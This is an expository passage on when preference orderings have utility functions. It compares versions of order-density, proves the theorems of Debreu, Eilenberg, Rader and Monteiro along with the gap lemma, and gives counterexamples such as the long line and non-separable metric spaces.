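Several conditions in the literature have similar names but are not all equivalent. Gorno and Monteiro warn that authors use "separable" in different senses. *Order-dense* is also used in different senses. Each row below gives a condition on a countable set D and shows whether such a D exists exactly when the ordering has a utility function.

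| Version | Condition on D | Equivalent to having a utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If x ≺ y, some d in D has x ≼ d ≼ y | Yes |
| Strict | If x ≺ y, some d in D has x ≺ d ≺ y | No, sufficient only |
| Two-point | If x ≺ y, some d and d′ in D have x ≼ d′ ≺ d ≼ y | Yes |
| Strict outside D | If x ≺ y and neither ties with a member of D, some d in D has x ≺ d ≺ y | Yes |
| Topological | D comes arbitrarily close to every option in the order topology, and there are countably many jumps | Yes |

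*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) calls the strict version "order dense" and the weak version "Debreu dense", whereas Ouwehand uses "order dense" for the weak version. As Aleskerov and colleagues point out, the strict version excludes the natural numbers, even though each natural number is its own utility. No set D can have a member strictly between 3 and 4. The strict version also excludes the lunch menu and the endless yes-or-no sequences, where nothing lies strictly between 0111... and 1000....

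The strict version holds exactly when the weak version holds and there are no jumps. A jump violates the strict version. Conversely, if the weak version holds, there are no jumps, and x ≺ y, we can find z strictly between x and y, and then z′ strictly between z and y. By the weak version, D has a member d with z ≼ d ≼ z′, so d lies strictly between x and y.

Voorneveld and Weibull credit the two-point version to Jean-Yves Jaffray. A set that satisfies it also satisfies the weak version, but the converse is false. If the only options are a ≺ b, the set {b} satisfies the weak version but not the two-point version, because it has only one member. We may therefore need a larger D, and the one we extracted from a utility function satisfies the two-point version. If x ≺ y is a jump, D contains options that tie with x and y. If x ≺ y is not a jump, choose z strictly between x and y. Either x ≺ z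 is a jump, and D contains options that tie with x and z, or D has a member strictly between x and z, and then another strictly between that member and y.

With two points, one sum is enough to define the utility function. If x ≼ d′ ≺ d ≼ y, then d counts in the weak sum for y but not in the weak sum for x. Voorneveld and Weibull use this sum to define utility on D, then extend it to the other options with a standard tool from measure theory that approximates the set of worse options from outside. The sum alone would represent the ordering, but their extension also gives the utility function a form of continuity.

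Dieter Sondermann in 1980 used the name perfect separability for the version that is strict only outside D. Voorneveld and Weibull report that this version implies the two-point version. It is also equivalent to the weak version with the same set D. If x or y ties with a member of D, that member satisfies the weak condition. If neither does, any d in D with x ≼ d ≼ y lies strictly between them.

The topological version is due to Isidore Fleischer (1961), and Mehta's *On a Theorem of Fleischer* (1986) states it for chains. The order topology is the notion of nearness that the ordering generates. A countable set comes arbitrarily close to every option if it has a member in every non-empty open interval and every non-empty open ray, where an open ray consists of everything better, or everything worse, than some option. If we add the options at both ends of every jump to such a set, it satisfies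 the weak version, because two options that do not form a jump have a non-empty open interval between them.

Conversely, suppose D satisfies the weak version. We already know there are countably many jumps, so we can again add their ends to D. Take any z in an open interval from x to y. If z is now in D, there is nothing to prove. If not, z is not the end of a jump, so some w lies strictly between x and z, and D has a member between w and z, which lies inside the interval. The same argument works for rays.

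Fleischer's condition needs both of its parts. The lexicographic ordering of pairs (x, y), where x is real and y is 0 or 1, has uncountably many jumps, even though the pairs with rational x come arbitrarily close to every option in the order topology. The lexicographic ordering of the whole plane has no jumps, but no countable set comes arbitrarily close to every point, because each of the uncountably many vertical lines contains an open interval.

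Mehta proves Fleischer's theorem by inserting a copy of an open interval of real numbers into every jump, which produces a larger ordering without jumps. Adding the rationals in those copies to the original countable set gives a countable order-dense set for the larger ordering. The larger ordering therefore has a utility function, and the restriction of that function to the original options represents the original ordering.

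### Who proved what

The oldest part of the argument is Georg Cantor's. According to *Order isomorphisms of countable dense real sets which are universal entire functions* (Gauthier, 2018), he showed in 1895 that any two countable dense sets of real numbers have the same order. *An alternative to back-and-forth* (2020) gives a more general form of the theorem, in which every countable chain that has no best or worst member, and has a third member strictly between any two, is a copy of the rationals in their usual order.

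Cantor also described which chains are copies of the whole real line, and Aleskerov and colleagues say that a countable set satisfying the strict condition is central to that result. A utility function only requires the chain to be a copy of some set of real numbers, which may have gaps. Cantor therefore supplied a method but not the criterion itself, and Varma (1989) says in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* that the modern proof of the criterion is based on a theorem of Cantor on ordered sets.

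Garrett Birkhoff had the criterion before Debreu, though it is often named after Debreu. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020), which also generalises the result, credits it to Birkhoff in 1948 and Debreu in 1954. *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I* (Droganova and Iliev, 2013) notes that the criterion in Fishburn's book is Birkhoff's condition for embedding a chain in the real line.

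Some accounts also credit Arthur Milgram for work published in 1939. Mandler, and Droganova and Iliev, start their attributions with Birkhoff, so Milgram's share of the credit is less certain than the others'.

According to Mehta, the proof of Fleischer's 1961 theorem rests on Birkhoff's theorem, so Fleischer did not discover the criterion independently. Fleischer's contribution was to separate the jumps from the rest of the condition. Jaffray's *Existence of a Continuous Utility Function* (1975) gave an elementary proof that such a function exists. Ouwehand found a similar argument independently and learned of Jaffray's from a referee.

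Gorno and Monteiro have since extended the criterion to relations that may be incomplete or intransitive. For these relations, they require only that tied options get equal numbers and that better options get higher numbers than worse ones.

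## Using continuity to show that a utility function exists

So far we have found countable order-dense sets by examining each ordering separately. For a continuous ordering, we can often get one from the set of options instead. If a countable set contains options arbitrarily close to every option, it may already be order-dense, or become so after a small addition, whatever the continuous ordering is. An economist can then use a utility function for a consumer without knowing the consumer's tastes.

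### Open sets and continuous orderings

Continuity depends on which options count as close to one another. In the plane, a set is open if each of its points has some disc around it that lies inside the set. The points with x₁ > 1 form an open set, but the points with x₁ ≥ 1 do not, because every disc around (1, 0) contains points with x₁ < 1. A set is closed if the points outside it form an open set, so the points with x₁ ≥ 1 form a closed set. If a sequence of points in a closed set approaches a limit, the limit is also in the set.

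A topology on a set of options specifies which of its subsets are open. The empty set and the whole set must be open, and so must every union of open sets and the intersection of any two open sets. A set with a topology is a topological space. A real-valued function u on such a space is continuous if, for every number r, the options with u(x) < r form an open set, and so do the options with u(x) > r.

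An ordering on a topological space is continuous if, for every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options at most as good as x are both closed. Because the ordering is complete, this means the set of options worse than x and the set of options better than x are both open.

Border's *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand* gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Whenever y is better than x, every option close enough to y is better than every option close enough to x. To derive this from the definition, suppose some z lies strictly between x and y. Then options near y are better than z, and options near x are worse than z. If nothing lies strictly between x and y, options near y are better than x, so they are at least as good as y, and options near x are worse than y, so they are at most as good as x.

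An ordering with a continuous utility function u is continuous, because the options worse than x are those with utility below u(x). But an ordering can have a utility function without being continuous. Suppose someone is indifferent among all positive numbers, is indifferent among zero and the negative numbers, and prefers any number in the first group to any in the second. The function that is 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise represents this ordering. The options at least as good as 1 are the positive numbers, which do not form a closed set because 1/n approaches 0, which is not positive. The theorems below show when continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist.

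### When more is better

The easiest case is a continuous, increasing ordering of bundles of n goods in any non-negative amounts, where "increasing" means that a bundle with more of every good is better. Wold studied such orderings, and Border gives a short proof that they have continuous utility functions.

Let u(x) be the t for which the bundle (t, …, t), which contains t units of every good, is exactly as good as x. For example, if someone ranks bundles of two goods by the product x₁x₂, then u(1, 4) = 2, because (2, 2) has the same product.

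We must show that exactly one such t exists. Let m be the smallest amount in x and M the largest. For every positive whole number n, the bundle with M + 1/n of every good has more of everything than x, so it is better. As n grows, these bundles approach (M, …, M), which by continuity is at least as good as x. Similarly, adding 1/n to every amount in x gives a bundle better than (m, …, m), so by continuity x is at least as good as (m, …, m).

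Let L be the set of all t ≥ 0 for which (t, …, t) is at most as good as x, and H the set of all t ≥ 0 for which it is at least as good as x. Neither set is empty, because m is in L and M is in H. Both are closed because preferences are continuous, and together they contain every t ≥ 0 because preferences are complete. Two non-empty closed sets that cover a half-line must overlap, so some t belongs to both. There is only one such t, because a larger t gives a better bundle.

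The function u ranks x and y correctly because u(x) and u(y) are the amounts in the equal-amount bundles that tie with x and y, respectively. It is also continuous. For any r ≥ 0, the bundles with u(x) < r are the ones worse than (r, …, r), and these form an open set. The bundles with u(x) > r are the ones better than (r, …, r), and these also form an open set.

The lexicographic ordering is increasing too, but the proof fails for it. For x = (1, 4), the bundle (t, t) is worse than x if t ≤ 1 and better if t > 1. So L contains the numbers from 0 to 1, and H contains all larger numbers. The two sets do not overlap, which is possible only because H is not closed.

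The proof also requires the line of equal-amount bundles to meet every indifference class. Suppose someone prefers bundles that are closer to three cups of coffee and one biscuit. Then (3, 1) is better than every bundle (t, t), so none of them is indifferent to it. This ordering is still continuous, and the negative of the distance from (3, 1) is a utility function for it. To show that every continuous ordering of bundles has a utility function, we need a proof that does not assume more is better.

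### Connected and separable spaces

A topological space is connected if it is not the union of two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. The plane is connected, and so is every interval of real numbers. The union of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] is not connected, because each interval is an open set within that space.

A space is separable if it has a countable subset with a member in every non-empty open set. The plane is separable because every disc contains a point whose coordinates are both rational.

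In 1941, Samuel Eilenberg proved that a continuous ordering without ties on a connected and separable space has a continuous utility function. Debreu's 1954 version allows ties (Khan and Uyanık, 2018, *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*).

To prove that a utility function exists, let D be a countable set with a member in every non-empty open set, and suppose that x ≺ y. By continuity, the set of options worse than y and the set of options better than x are both open. Neither is empty, because x is in the first and y is in the second. Together they cover the whole space, since an option that is not worse than y is at least as good as y and so better than x. The space is connected, so the two sets must overlap. Their overlap, the set of options strictly between x and y, is open and non-empty, so it contains a member of D. D is therefore order-dense, and the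 ordering has a utility function.

The bundles with rational coordinates are not order-dense in the lexicographic plane. None of them lies between (√2, 0) and (√2, 1), which is possible because the set of bundles between those two is not open in the plane. When an ordering is continuous, the options ranked strictly between two others always form an open set. If the space of options is also connected, that set is nonempty whenever one of the two is strictly preferred to the other, so the ordering has no jumps.

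Continuity on a connected space is a stronger assumption than it looks. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that on a connected space, a transitive relation with at least one strict preference must be complete if it is continuous. (For relations that may be incomplete, continuity means that the sets defined by "at least as good" and "at most as good" are closed and those defined by "better" and "worse" are open.) Khan and Uyanık show that in Debreu's theorem, both completeness and full transitivity follow from the other assumptions and a weaker form of transitivity. These results contrast with a remark they quote from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, that topological assumptions by themselves are merely technical and have no empirical implications.

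They also give an example in which a few choices refute the combination of continuity and the assumption that a person is never indifferent between different amounts of a good. The person chooses 1 from {0, 1}, 2 from {1, 2} and 0 from {2, 0}, so 1 is better than 0 and 2 is worse than 0. If both assumptions held, the amounts better than 0 and the amounts worse than 0 would split the interval from 1 to 2 into two non-empty open sets, which is impossible because the interval is connected. The choice from {1, 2} is not needed for this argument. They note that Wakker himself went on to say that continuity may have empirical meaning when combined with other conditions.

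### Second countable spaces

Eilenberg's theorem does not apply if some goods come only in whole units. For example, if a bundle consists of a number of cars and an amount of petrol, the space of bundles is a series of separate half-lines, one for each number of cars. Debreu also proved a theorem that covers this case.

A space is second countable if it has a countable collection of open sets, called a countable base, such that every open set is a union of sets in the collection. In the plane, the open discs with rational radius and rational centre coordinates form a countable base. A second countable space is separable, because picking one point from each non-empty set in the base gives a countable dense set. A subset of a second countable space is also second countable, because intersecting each set in the base with the subset gives a countable base for the subset.

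Debreu's theorem is that every continuous ordering on a second countable space has a continuous utility function. To prove that a utility function exists, we again look for a countable order-dense set. We pick one option from each non-empty set in a countable base. If x ≺ y and something lies strictly between them, the options between them form a non-empty open set, which contains a non-empty set from the base and therefore one of the options we picked.

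The remaining pairs are jumps. Let x ≺ y be a jump. The set of options worse than y is open and contains x, so some set B in the base contains x and consists only of options worse than y. Let x′ ≺ y′ be another jump, higher in the ordering, so that x′ is at least as good as y. The base set we choose for this jump contains x′, but B does not, because x′ is not worse than y. Different jumps in the chain therefore have different base sets, and since the base is countable, there are only countably many jumps. If we add one option from each end of every jump, the set remains countable and becomes order-dense.

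Eilenberg's theorem uses connectedness to rule out jumps, whereas Debreu's allows jumps and uses the topology's countable base to show that there are only countably many. Every set of bundles of n goods is second countable in the usual topology, so a continuous ordering of such bundles always has a continuous utility function. This holds even if the set is not connected or the ordering does not always rank larger bundles higher.

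If the topology comes from a distance, separable and second countable mean the same thing, so Debreu's theorem includes Eilenberg's, as Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009) point out in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*. They also mention a space on which the two conditions differ. It consists of the infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, with the weak topology, which defines closeness by finitely many linear measurements at a time. This space is separable and connected but not second countable, so Eilenberg's theorem applies to it and Debreu's does not.

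Varma relaxes connectedness instead. A component of a space is a connected part that isn't inside a larger connected part. In the example with cars and petrol, the components are the half-lines. Varma shows that on a separable space with at most countably many components, every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function.

We can prove that a utility function exists by counting jumps again. If x ≺ y is a jump, the options at most as good as x are exactly the options worse than y, so they form a set that is both closed and open. A component cannot lie partly inside such a set and partly outside it, so the component that contains x contains nothing better than x. If x′ ≺ y′ is a higher jump, x′ is better than x, so it belongs to another component. There are therefore at most as many jumps as components, and we can add the ends of the jumps to D as before.

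### Making the utility function continuous

These proofs give a countable order-dense set and hence a utility function, but proving the theorems also requires showing that a continuous one exists. The function built from sums of weights may have jumps even if the ordering is continuous. Debreu's original 1954 proof contained an error, which he corrected in 1964 using a result about sets of real numbers now called the gap lemma.

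Suppose we rank the numbers from 0 to 2 by size and use the function u(x) = x for x < 1 and u(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 1. This is a utility function, but it jumps at 1. Its values fill [0, 1) and [2, 3] but skip the half-open interval [1, 2), which includes 1 but not 2. If we subtract 1 from every value that is at least 2, the values fill [0, 2] and the function becomes u(x) = x, which is continuous.

A gap in a set S of real numbers is an interval of positive length that contains no member of S, has members of S on both sides, and cannot be extended without including a member of S. A gap is open if both of its endpoints belong to S. The gap lemma says that for every set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap in g(S) is open. If u is a utility function and S is the set of its values, then v(x) = g(u(x)) is a utility function for the same ordering.

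A utility function can be continuous even if its range has open gaps, so these gaps don't need to be closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, ranked by size. The function u(x) = x leaves the open gap (1, 2), but 1 and 2 form a jump in the ordering, with no option ranked between them. The options with utility below 1.5 are therefore the options worse than 2, which form an open set.

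The same reasoning shows that v is continuous if the ordering is. For any number r, we need the options with v(x) < r to form an open set. There are four cases.

- If r is the value of some option y, these are the options worse than y.
- If r lies in a gap, the upper end of the gap is the value of some option y, and these are again the options worse than y.
- If r is above or below every value, the set is everything or nothing.
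- Otherwise there are values below r that come arbitrarily close to it. An option then has a value below r exactly when it is worse than some y with v(y) < r, so the set is a union of open sets.

The argument for v(x) > r is the same with the directions reversed.

Debreu's proof of the lemma is four pages long, which Ouwehand says is why textbooks such as Fishburn's omit it. Ouwehand shows that the midpoint construction from the previous section already avoids half-open gaps. Suppose we split the countable set D into a lower part A, which has no best member, and an upper part B, and that a gap of positive length separates their values. Eventually, the best member of A placed so far and the worst member of B placed so far both have values that are closer to the gap than the gap is wide. Since A has no best member, some later member of D must fall between these two. The first one to do so gets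 the midpoint of their values, which lies inside the gap. This is a contradiction, because that member belongs to A or B and neither has values in the gap. The same argument applies if B has no worst member.

A gap can therefore remain only if A has a best member and B has a worst member. Their values are the ends of the gap, so the gap is open. Extending the function from D to the other options by least upper bounds creates no other gaps. (Ouwehand's write-up chooses the two members near the edges without checking that no others already lie between them. Taking the nearest ones placed so far corrects this.)

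*Open gaps, metrization and utility* (Herden and Mehta, 1996) shows that the gap lemma and Debreu's theorem on continuous utility functions can each be used to prove the other. It also derives Debreu's theorem from a result by Alexandroff and Urysohn about when a topology comes from a distance. Varma proves continuity using only the order of the real numbers, not distances or sums.

The function v is continuous in every topology in which the ordering is continuous. The order topology has the fewest open sets of these topologies. Its open sets are the unions of open intervals and open rays of the ordering, together with the whole set. The other topologies only add open sets, so if v is continuous in the order topology, it is continuous in all of them.

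The order topology can differ from the usual one even on a set of real numbers. Campión and colleagues give the example of the numbers below 0 together with the numbers from 3 upwards. This set has two separate parts in the usual topology, but in the order topology it is a copy of the whole real line, because the negative numbers converge to 3 as they increase towards 0. The function u(x) = x is therefore continuous in the usual topology of this set but not in its order topology. Subtracting 3 from the function's values on the upper part makes it continuous in both.

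### Semicontinuous orderings

Half of continuity is often enough to show that a utility function exists. Suppose a dish can contain up to one gram of salt, and someone prefers less salt to more, except that they like a dish with no salt least of all. The function that assigns −x to a positive amount x and −2 to no salt represents this preference. But there is no best amount, because half of any positive amount is better. The preference is not continuous at zero, because amounts keep getting better as they shrink towards zero, yet zero is the worst option.

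An ordering is upper semicontinuous if, for every x, the options worse than x form an open set. This condition excludes the salt example, since the only option worse than one gram is zero, and zero alone is not an open set. It allows a sudden improvement at a threshold as long as the threshold itself counts as better. For example, a student who cares only whether a mark is at least 50 has an upper semicontinuous ordering that is not continuous.

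Upper semicontinuity guarantees a best option on any compact set. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them cover it. In the plane, the compact sets are the closed and bounded sets. Voorneveld and Weibull prove the result by contradiction. If there were no best option, every option would be worse than some y, so the sets of options worse than each y would cover the compact set. These sets are open by upper semicontinuity, so finitely many of them, for y₁ to yₖ, would also cover it. But the best of y₁ to yₖ is not worse than any of them, so none of these sets contains it.

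Trout Rader proved in 1963 that an upper semicontinuous ordering on a second countable space has an upper semicontinuous utility function, meaning a utility function u for which the options with u(x) < r form an open set for every r. It is easy to show that some utility function exists. Let B₁, B₂, … be the non-empty sets in a countable base, and let u(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which every member of Bₙ is worse than x. If x ≺ y, every term in the sum for x is also in the sum for y. The options worse than y form an open set containing x, so some Bₙ contains x and lies inside that set. The sum for y therefore includes 2⁻ⁿ, but the sum for x does not, because x is in Bₙ and is not worse than itself. So u(x) < u(y).

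However, this u need not be upper semicontinuous. Rank the numbers from −1 to 1 by the larger of x and 0, so that all numbers up to 0 tie. Nothing is worse than these numbers, so u is 0 at each of them. For every x > 0, u(x) includes the weights of all base sets of negative numbers. Let c > 0 be the total of those weights, so that u(x) ≥ c. The options with u(x) < c are then the numbers from −1 to 0, which do not form an open set because positive numbers come arbitrarily close to 0.

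Mehta (1997), in *A remark on a utility representation theorem of Rader*, claimed to have found an error in Rader's own proof. Campión and colleagues say that later work, including a paper by Isler, corrected it. The theorem itself is true, and Bosi and Franzoi discuss its extension to orderings that leave some pairs of options unranked.

Voorneveld and Weibull construct a suitable function by taking a set D that satisfies the two-point version of order-density, giving its members weights that add up to 1, and extending the weak sum from D to all options. In essence, the function assigns each option x the greatest lower bound of the sums for the members of D that are at least as good as x, or 1 if D has no such members.

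Because this function approximates x from above, its value cannot suddenly rise just above x. If members of D come arbitrarily close above x in the ordering, the weight between them and x shrinks to zero. If they do not, either x is a best option or there is a jump just above it, and in both cases the options at most as good as x form an open set. In the example with the numbers from −1 to 1, the value at 0 now includes the weights of the members of D that tie with 0, so the values at positive numbers approach it as those numbers approach 0.

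### Continuous orderings with no utility function

Every ordering is continuous in its own order topology, so continuity alone cannot guarantee a utility function. The theorems also need conditions on the space. Three versions of the lexicographic ordering show what happens when one of the conditions is missing.

| Options and topology | Continuous ordering? | Connected? | Separable? | Second countable? |
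|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plane, usual topology | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The square [0, 1] × [0, 1], order topology | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [0, 1] × {0, 1}, order topology | Yes | No | Yes | No |

By the rule for two sets of numbers, none of these orderings has a utility function.

The lexicographic square is not separable, for the same reason as the lexicographic plane: it has an open interval on each of uncountably many vertical lines. It is connected because it has no jumps and every non-empty set of points has a least upper bound. If the first coordinates in the set have a largest value a, the bound is (a, b), where b is the least upper bound of the second coordinates that occur with a. If the first coordinates have no largest value, the bound is (a, 0), where a is their least upper bound.

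Suppose that two non-overlapping open sets U and V cover the square, and that some p in U is worse than some q in V. Let s be the least upper bound of the points of U that are at most as good as q. If s is in U, then it is worse than q. Because U is open and there are no jumps, U contains points slightly better than s that are still worse than q, so s is not an upper bound. If s is in V, then V contains an interval just below s, so a worse point would also be an upper bound. Both cases are impossible, so the square is connected.

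This argument depends on the square including its edges. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (Bosi and Estevan, 2024) uses the lexicographic ordering of the open square, where both coordinates lie strictly between 0 and 1. That space is not connected in its order topology, because each vertical line without its endpoints is an open set. In the closed square, every open interval around (a, 0) with a > 0 also contains points with smaller first coordinates, so the vertical line through (a, 0) is not open.

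In the open square, continuous functions can distinguish any two points without reversing the ranking. For each r between 0 and 1, Bosi and Estevan define a function uᵣ that is 0 at points whose first coordinate is below r, 1 at points whose first coordinate is above r, and y at the point (r, y). Each uᵣ is continuous in the order topology and never gives a better point a lower value. If two points differ only in their second coordinate, the function for their vertical line distinguishes them. If countably many such functions u₁, u₂ and so on could distinguish every pair, the sum of 2⁻ⁿuₙ would be a continuous utility function. But the open square needs uncountably many, so this construction fails.

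The space [0, 1] × {0, 1}, like the earlier version with all real first coordinates, is separable but has a jump between (a, 0) and (a, 1) for every a. Each jump divides the space into two open sets, the options below it and the options above it, so the space is not connected. It is not second countable either, because a countable base allows only countably many jumps, as shown in the proof of Debreu's theorem. Varma's theorem does not apply because the jumps split the space into uncountably many components.

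### The order topology as a test

An ordering has a utility function exactly when its order topology is second countable. The ordering is continuous in its order topology, so if that topology is second countable, Debreu's theorem gives a utility function. Conversely, if the ordering has a utility function, the previous section showed that some countable set D satisfies the two-point version of order-density. The open intervals and open rays with endpoints in D, together with the whole set, then form a countable base for the order topology.

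To check this, let z lie strictly between x and y. The two-point condition for x ≺ z gives a member of D that is at least as good as x and worse than z. For z ≺ y, it gives a member that is better than z and no better than y. The open interval between these two members contains z and lies inside the interval from x to y. The same argument works for rays.

Fleischer's version of the criterion required a separable order topology and countably many jumps. Second countability combines these two requirements. Together with the gap lemma, this test shows that every representable ordering has a utility function that is continuous in the order topology. Even the ranking of the plane by the first coordinate rounded down has one, although it has no utility function that is continuous in the usual topology. Each strip of points with the same rounded coordinate is open in the order topology, so the function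 can jump between neighbouring strips and still be continuous.

We can always make an ordering continuous by switching to its order topology, but that topology may not meet the theorems' other conditions. The plane, for example, is second countable in its usual topology but not even separable in the order topology of the lexicographic ordering.

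## Continuous orderings on spaces too large for a utility function

In the previous section, the continuous orderings without a utility function all relied on a topology derived from the ordering itself. Economists more often start with a distance between options and ask which orderings are continuous under that distance. If the space is large enough, some of these continuous orderings still have no utility function. The standard example ranks options in a sequence too long to fit in the real line.

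### The first uncountable ordinal

A chain is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has a lowest member. The whole numbers are well-ordered, and they remain so if we add a prize ranked above all of them. The positive fractions ranked by size are not well-ordered, because there is no smallest one. Ernst Zermelo proved, using the axiom of choice, that every set can be well-ordered.

The first uncountable ordinal, written ω₁, can be constructed from a well-ordering of the real numbers, which is unrelated to their size. If some element in this ordering has uncountably many others below it, we remove the lowest such element and everything above it. Otherwise we keep the whole chain. The resulting chain, ω₁, is uncountable and well-ordered, and each of its elements has only countably many others below it. These elements are the countable ordinals, which begin 0, 1, 2 and so on. The lowest one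 above all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

There is no highest countable ordinal, because the uncountable set ω₁ would then consist of only that ordinal and the countably many below it. So every α in ω₁ has a successor α + 1 in ω₁, the lowest element above it.

The countable ordinals, which form the set ω₁, can be ranked so that larger ordinals are preferred. Each α forms a jump with α + 1, so ω₁ has uncountably many jumps. If a utility function u represented this ranking, a different rational would lie between u(α) and u(α + 1) for each α. There are only countably many rationals, so no such function exists.

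This proof uses jumps, but ω₁ is so long that it would have no utility function even if we filled them in. An ordering is countably bounded if some countable set B of options has, for every option x, a member at most as good as x and a member at least as good as x. The real numbers are countably bounded, since the integers form such a set. No countable set bounds ω₁. If B is a countable set of countable ordinals, the ordinals no higher than some member of B form a countable union of countable sets, which is countable, so some element of ω₁ is above every member of B.

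Every ordering with a utility function is countably bounded. If some option has the highest utility, B can include that option. If not, B can include a sequence of options whose utilities approach the utility function's least upper bound, or grow without limit if there is no upper bound. Options that bound the ordering from below can be chosen in the same way.

If we stop at any countable ordinal, however, we have only countably many options, so a utility function exists for that initial stretch of ω₁. No single function works for all the stretches at once.

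### The long line

To remove the jumps, we put a copy of the open interval (0, 1) between each countable ordinal and its successor. The result is the long line, whose points we can write as α + t, where α is a countable ordinal and 0 ≤ t < 1. It has no utility function because it contains ω₁.

Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, show that for every countable ordinal α > 0 the stretch from 0 to α is a copy of the ordinary interval [0, 1]. To construct the copy, list the ordinals below α and give the n-th one the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Let f(β) be the total weight of the ordinals below β, and place the point β + t at f(β) plus t times the weight of β. The points from β up to β + 1 then fill the interval from f(β) to f(β + 1). These intervals leave no gaps, even at an ordinal such as ω that has no immediate predecessor, because f(ω) is the limit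 of f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. Dividing everything by f(α) gives a copy of [0, 1].

(Arias de Reyna and colleagues start from any placement of the ordinals in [0, 1] that preserves their order, but some placements leave gaps. If 0, 1, 2 and so on approach 1/2 and ω sits at 1, nothing fills the space between. The weights avoid this.)

So the options up to any given point on the long line are ordered like an ordinary interval of real numbers. The whole long line is also connected in its order topology.

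### Every non-separable metric space

A metric space is a set with a distance d(x, y) between any two points. The distance is the same in both directions, is zero only from a point to itself, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. Arias de Reyna and colleagues proved that every non-separable metric space has a continuous ordering that no utility function represents. Estevez Toranzo and Hervés-Beloso published the theorem in a journal two years later, in *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations* (1995). The proof transfers the ranking of the long line to the space.

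The proof begins by finding uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. For each positive integer n, choose a maximal set Dₙ of points at least 1/n apart. Every point of the space is then less than 1/n from some member of Dₙ, since otherwise it could be added to the set. If every Dₙ were countable, their union would be a countable dense set, and the space would be separable. The space is not separable, so Dₙ is uncountable for some n. For this n, let ε = 1/(3n), so that the points in Dₙ are at least 3ε apart.

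Next, we assign a different point x_α of Dₙ to each countable ordinal α > 0. Dₙ has enough points because no uncountable set is smaller than ω₁. Around each x_α, we take the closed ball of radius ε. Points in different balls are at least ε apart.

Now define a function U from the space to the long line. Points outside all the balls get the value 0. In the ball around x_α, the value rises from 0 at distance ε to α at the centre. For this we use a copy φ_α of the stretch from 0 to α, with φ_α(0) = 0 and φ_α(ε) = α, and set

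U(x) = φ_α(ε − d(x, x_α)).

The result is like a plain with uncountably many hills, all equally wide, where the hill numbered α has height α.

U is continuous. Two points closer than ε can't belong to different balls, so around any point there is a small region that meets at most one ball. Within a ball, U changes continuously with distance from the centre and reaches 0 at the edge, matching its value outside the balls.

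Let x be at least as good as y if U(x) ≥ U(y). This is a preference ordering because the long line is a chain, and it is continuous because U is. But it isn't countably bounded, because for any countable set of options, some countable ordinal β lies above all their values, and x_β is better than all of them. So no utility function represents the ordering.

Conversely, a separable metric space is second countable, so by Debreu's theorem every continuous ordering on it has a utility function. Separability is therefore necessary and sufficient for a metric space to have this property.

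### Where economists meet such spaces

A stream of consumption over an endless future is a sequence of numbers, one for each period. Suppose each stream is bounded, and the distance between two streams is the least upper bound of the absolute differences between them in each period. Any two different streams of 0s and 1s are then at distance 1, so balls of radius 1/3 around them don't overlap. There are uncountably many of these balls, so any countable set misses some of them, and the space is therefore not separable.

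The same mathematics applies to contingent goods, where an option states how much the person gets in each possible state of the world. Campión and colleagues mention another case, in which goods vary in quality along a continuous scale and a bundle is a measure recording how much of each quality it contains. One unit of any exact quality is the same distance from one unit of any other, so with uncountably many qualities this space isn't separable either. They point out that some approaches to general equilibrium with infinitely many goods use the set of utility levels that the consumers can jointly reach. That set is defined only if each consumer has a utility function.

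The product topology restores the guarantee that every continuous ordering has a utility function. In this topology, two streams are close if their amounts are close in some finite number of periods, whatever happens in the others. It is second countable, because rational intervals for finitely many periods give a countable base. But fewer orderings are continuous in it. For example, the ordering that ranks streams by their greatest lower bound is continuous for the distance above but not in the product topology. The streams with 1 in the first n periods and 0 afterwards approach the stream that is always 1 as n grows. Each of them ties with the stream of 0s, but their limit ranks above it.

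*Future-blindness and the product topology* (2026) compares several topologies on the bounded streams and gives a utility function that is continuous in one but not in another.

### Monteiro's theorem

The ordering with the hills has no utility function because it is not countably bounded. Paulo Monteiro proved in *Some results on the existence of utility functions on path connected spaces* (1987) that on many spaces, this is the only reason a continuous ordering can lack a utility function.

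A space is path-connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points. Convex sets of bundles are path-connected because they contain the straight line between any two of their members. Monteiro proved that a continuous ordering on a path-connected space has a continuous utility function if and only if the ordering is countably bounded.

We have already seen that an ordering with a utility function is countably bounded. In *Continuous Order Representability Properties of Topological Spaces and Algebraic Structures*, Campión, Candeal and colleagues (2012) give a short proof of the converse, which they credit to an anonymous referee. The proof here uses the same idea.

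Let B be a countable set that bounds the ordering. Pick one member b₀ and draw a path from b₀ to each of the others. Let P be the union of these paths. P is connected because all the paths share b₀, and separable because the points the paths reach at rational times form a countable dense subset of P. By Debreu's version of Eilenberg's theorem, the ordering restricted to P has a utility function.

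We still need utilities for the options outside P. For any option x, the members of P that are at most as good as x form a closed subset of P, and so do those that are at least as good as x. Together these subsets cover P, and neither is empty because P contains B. Since P is connected, they overlap, so some p in P ties with x. We give x the utility of p. The gap lemma then turns this function into a continuous one.

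The size of the rest of the space makes no difference, because a countable network of paths already passes through every indifference class.

It follows that every continuous ordering with a best and a worst option on a path-connected space has a utility function, because those two options bound the ordering. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2009), in *Existence, continuity and utility representation of strictly monotonic preferences*, apply this result to bundles that contain between zero and one unit of each good, with possibly as many goods as real numbers. If more of a good is never worse, the empty bundle is a worst option and the full bundle is a best one, so every such continuous ordering has a utility function, however many goods there are.

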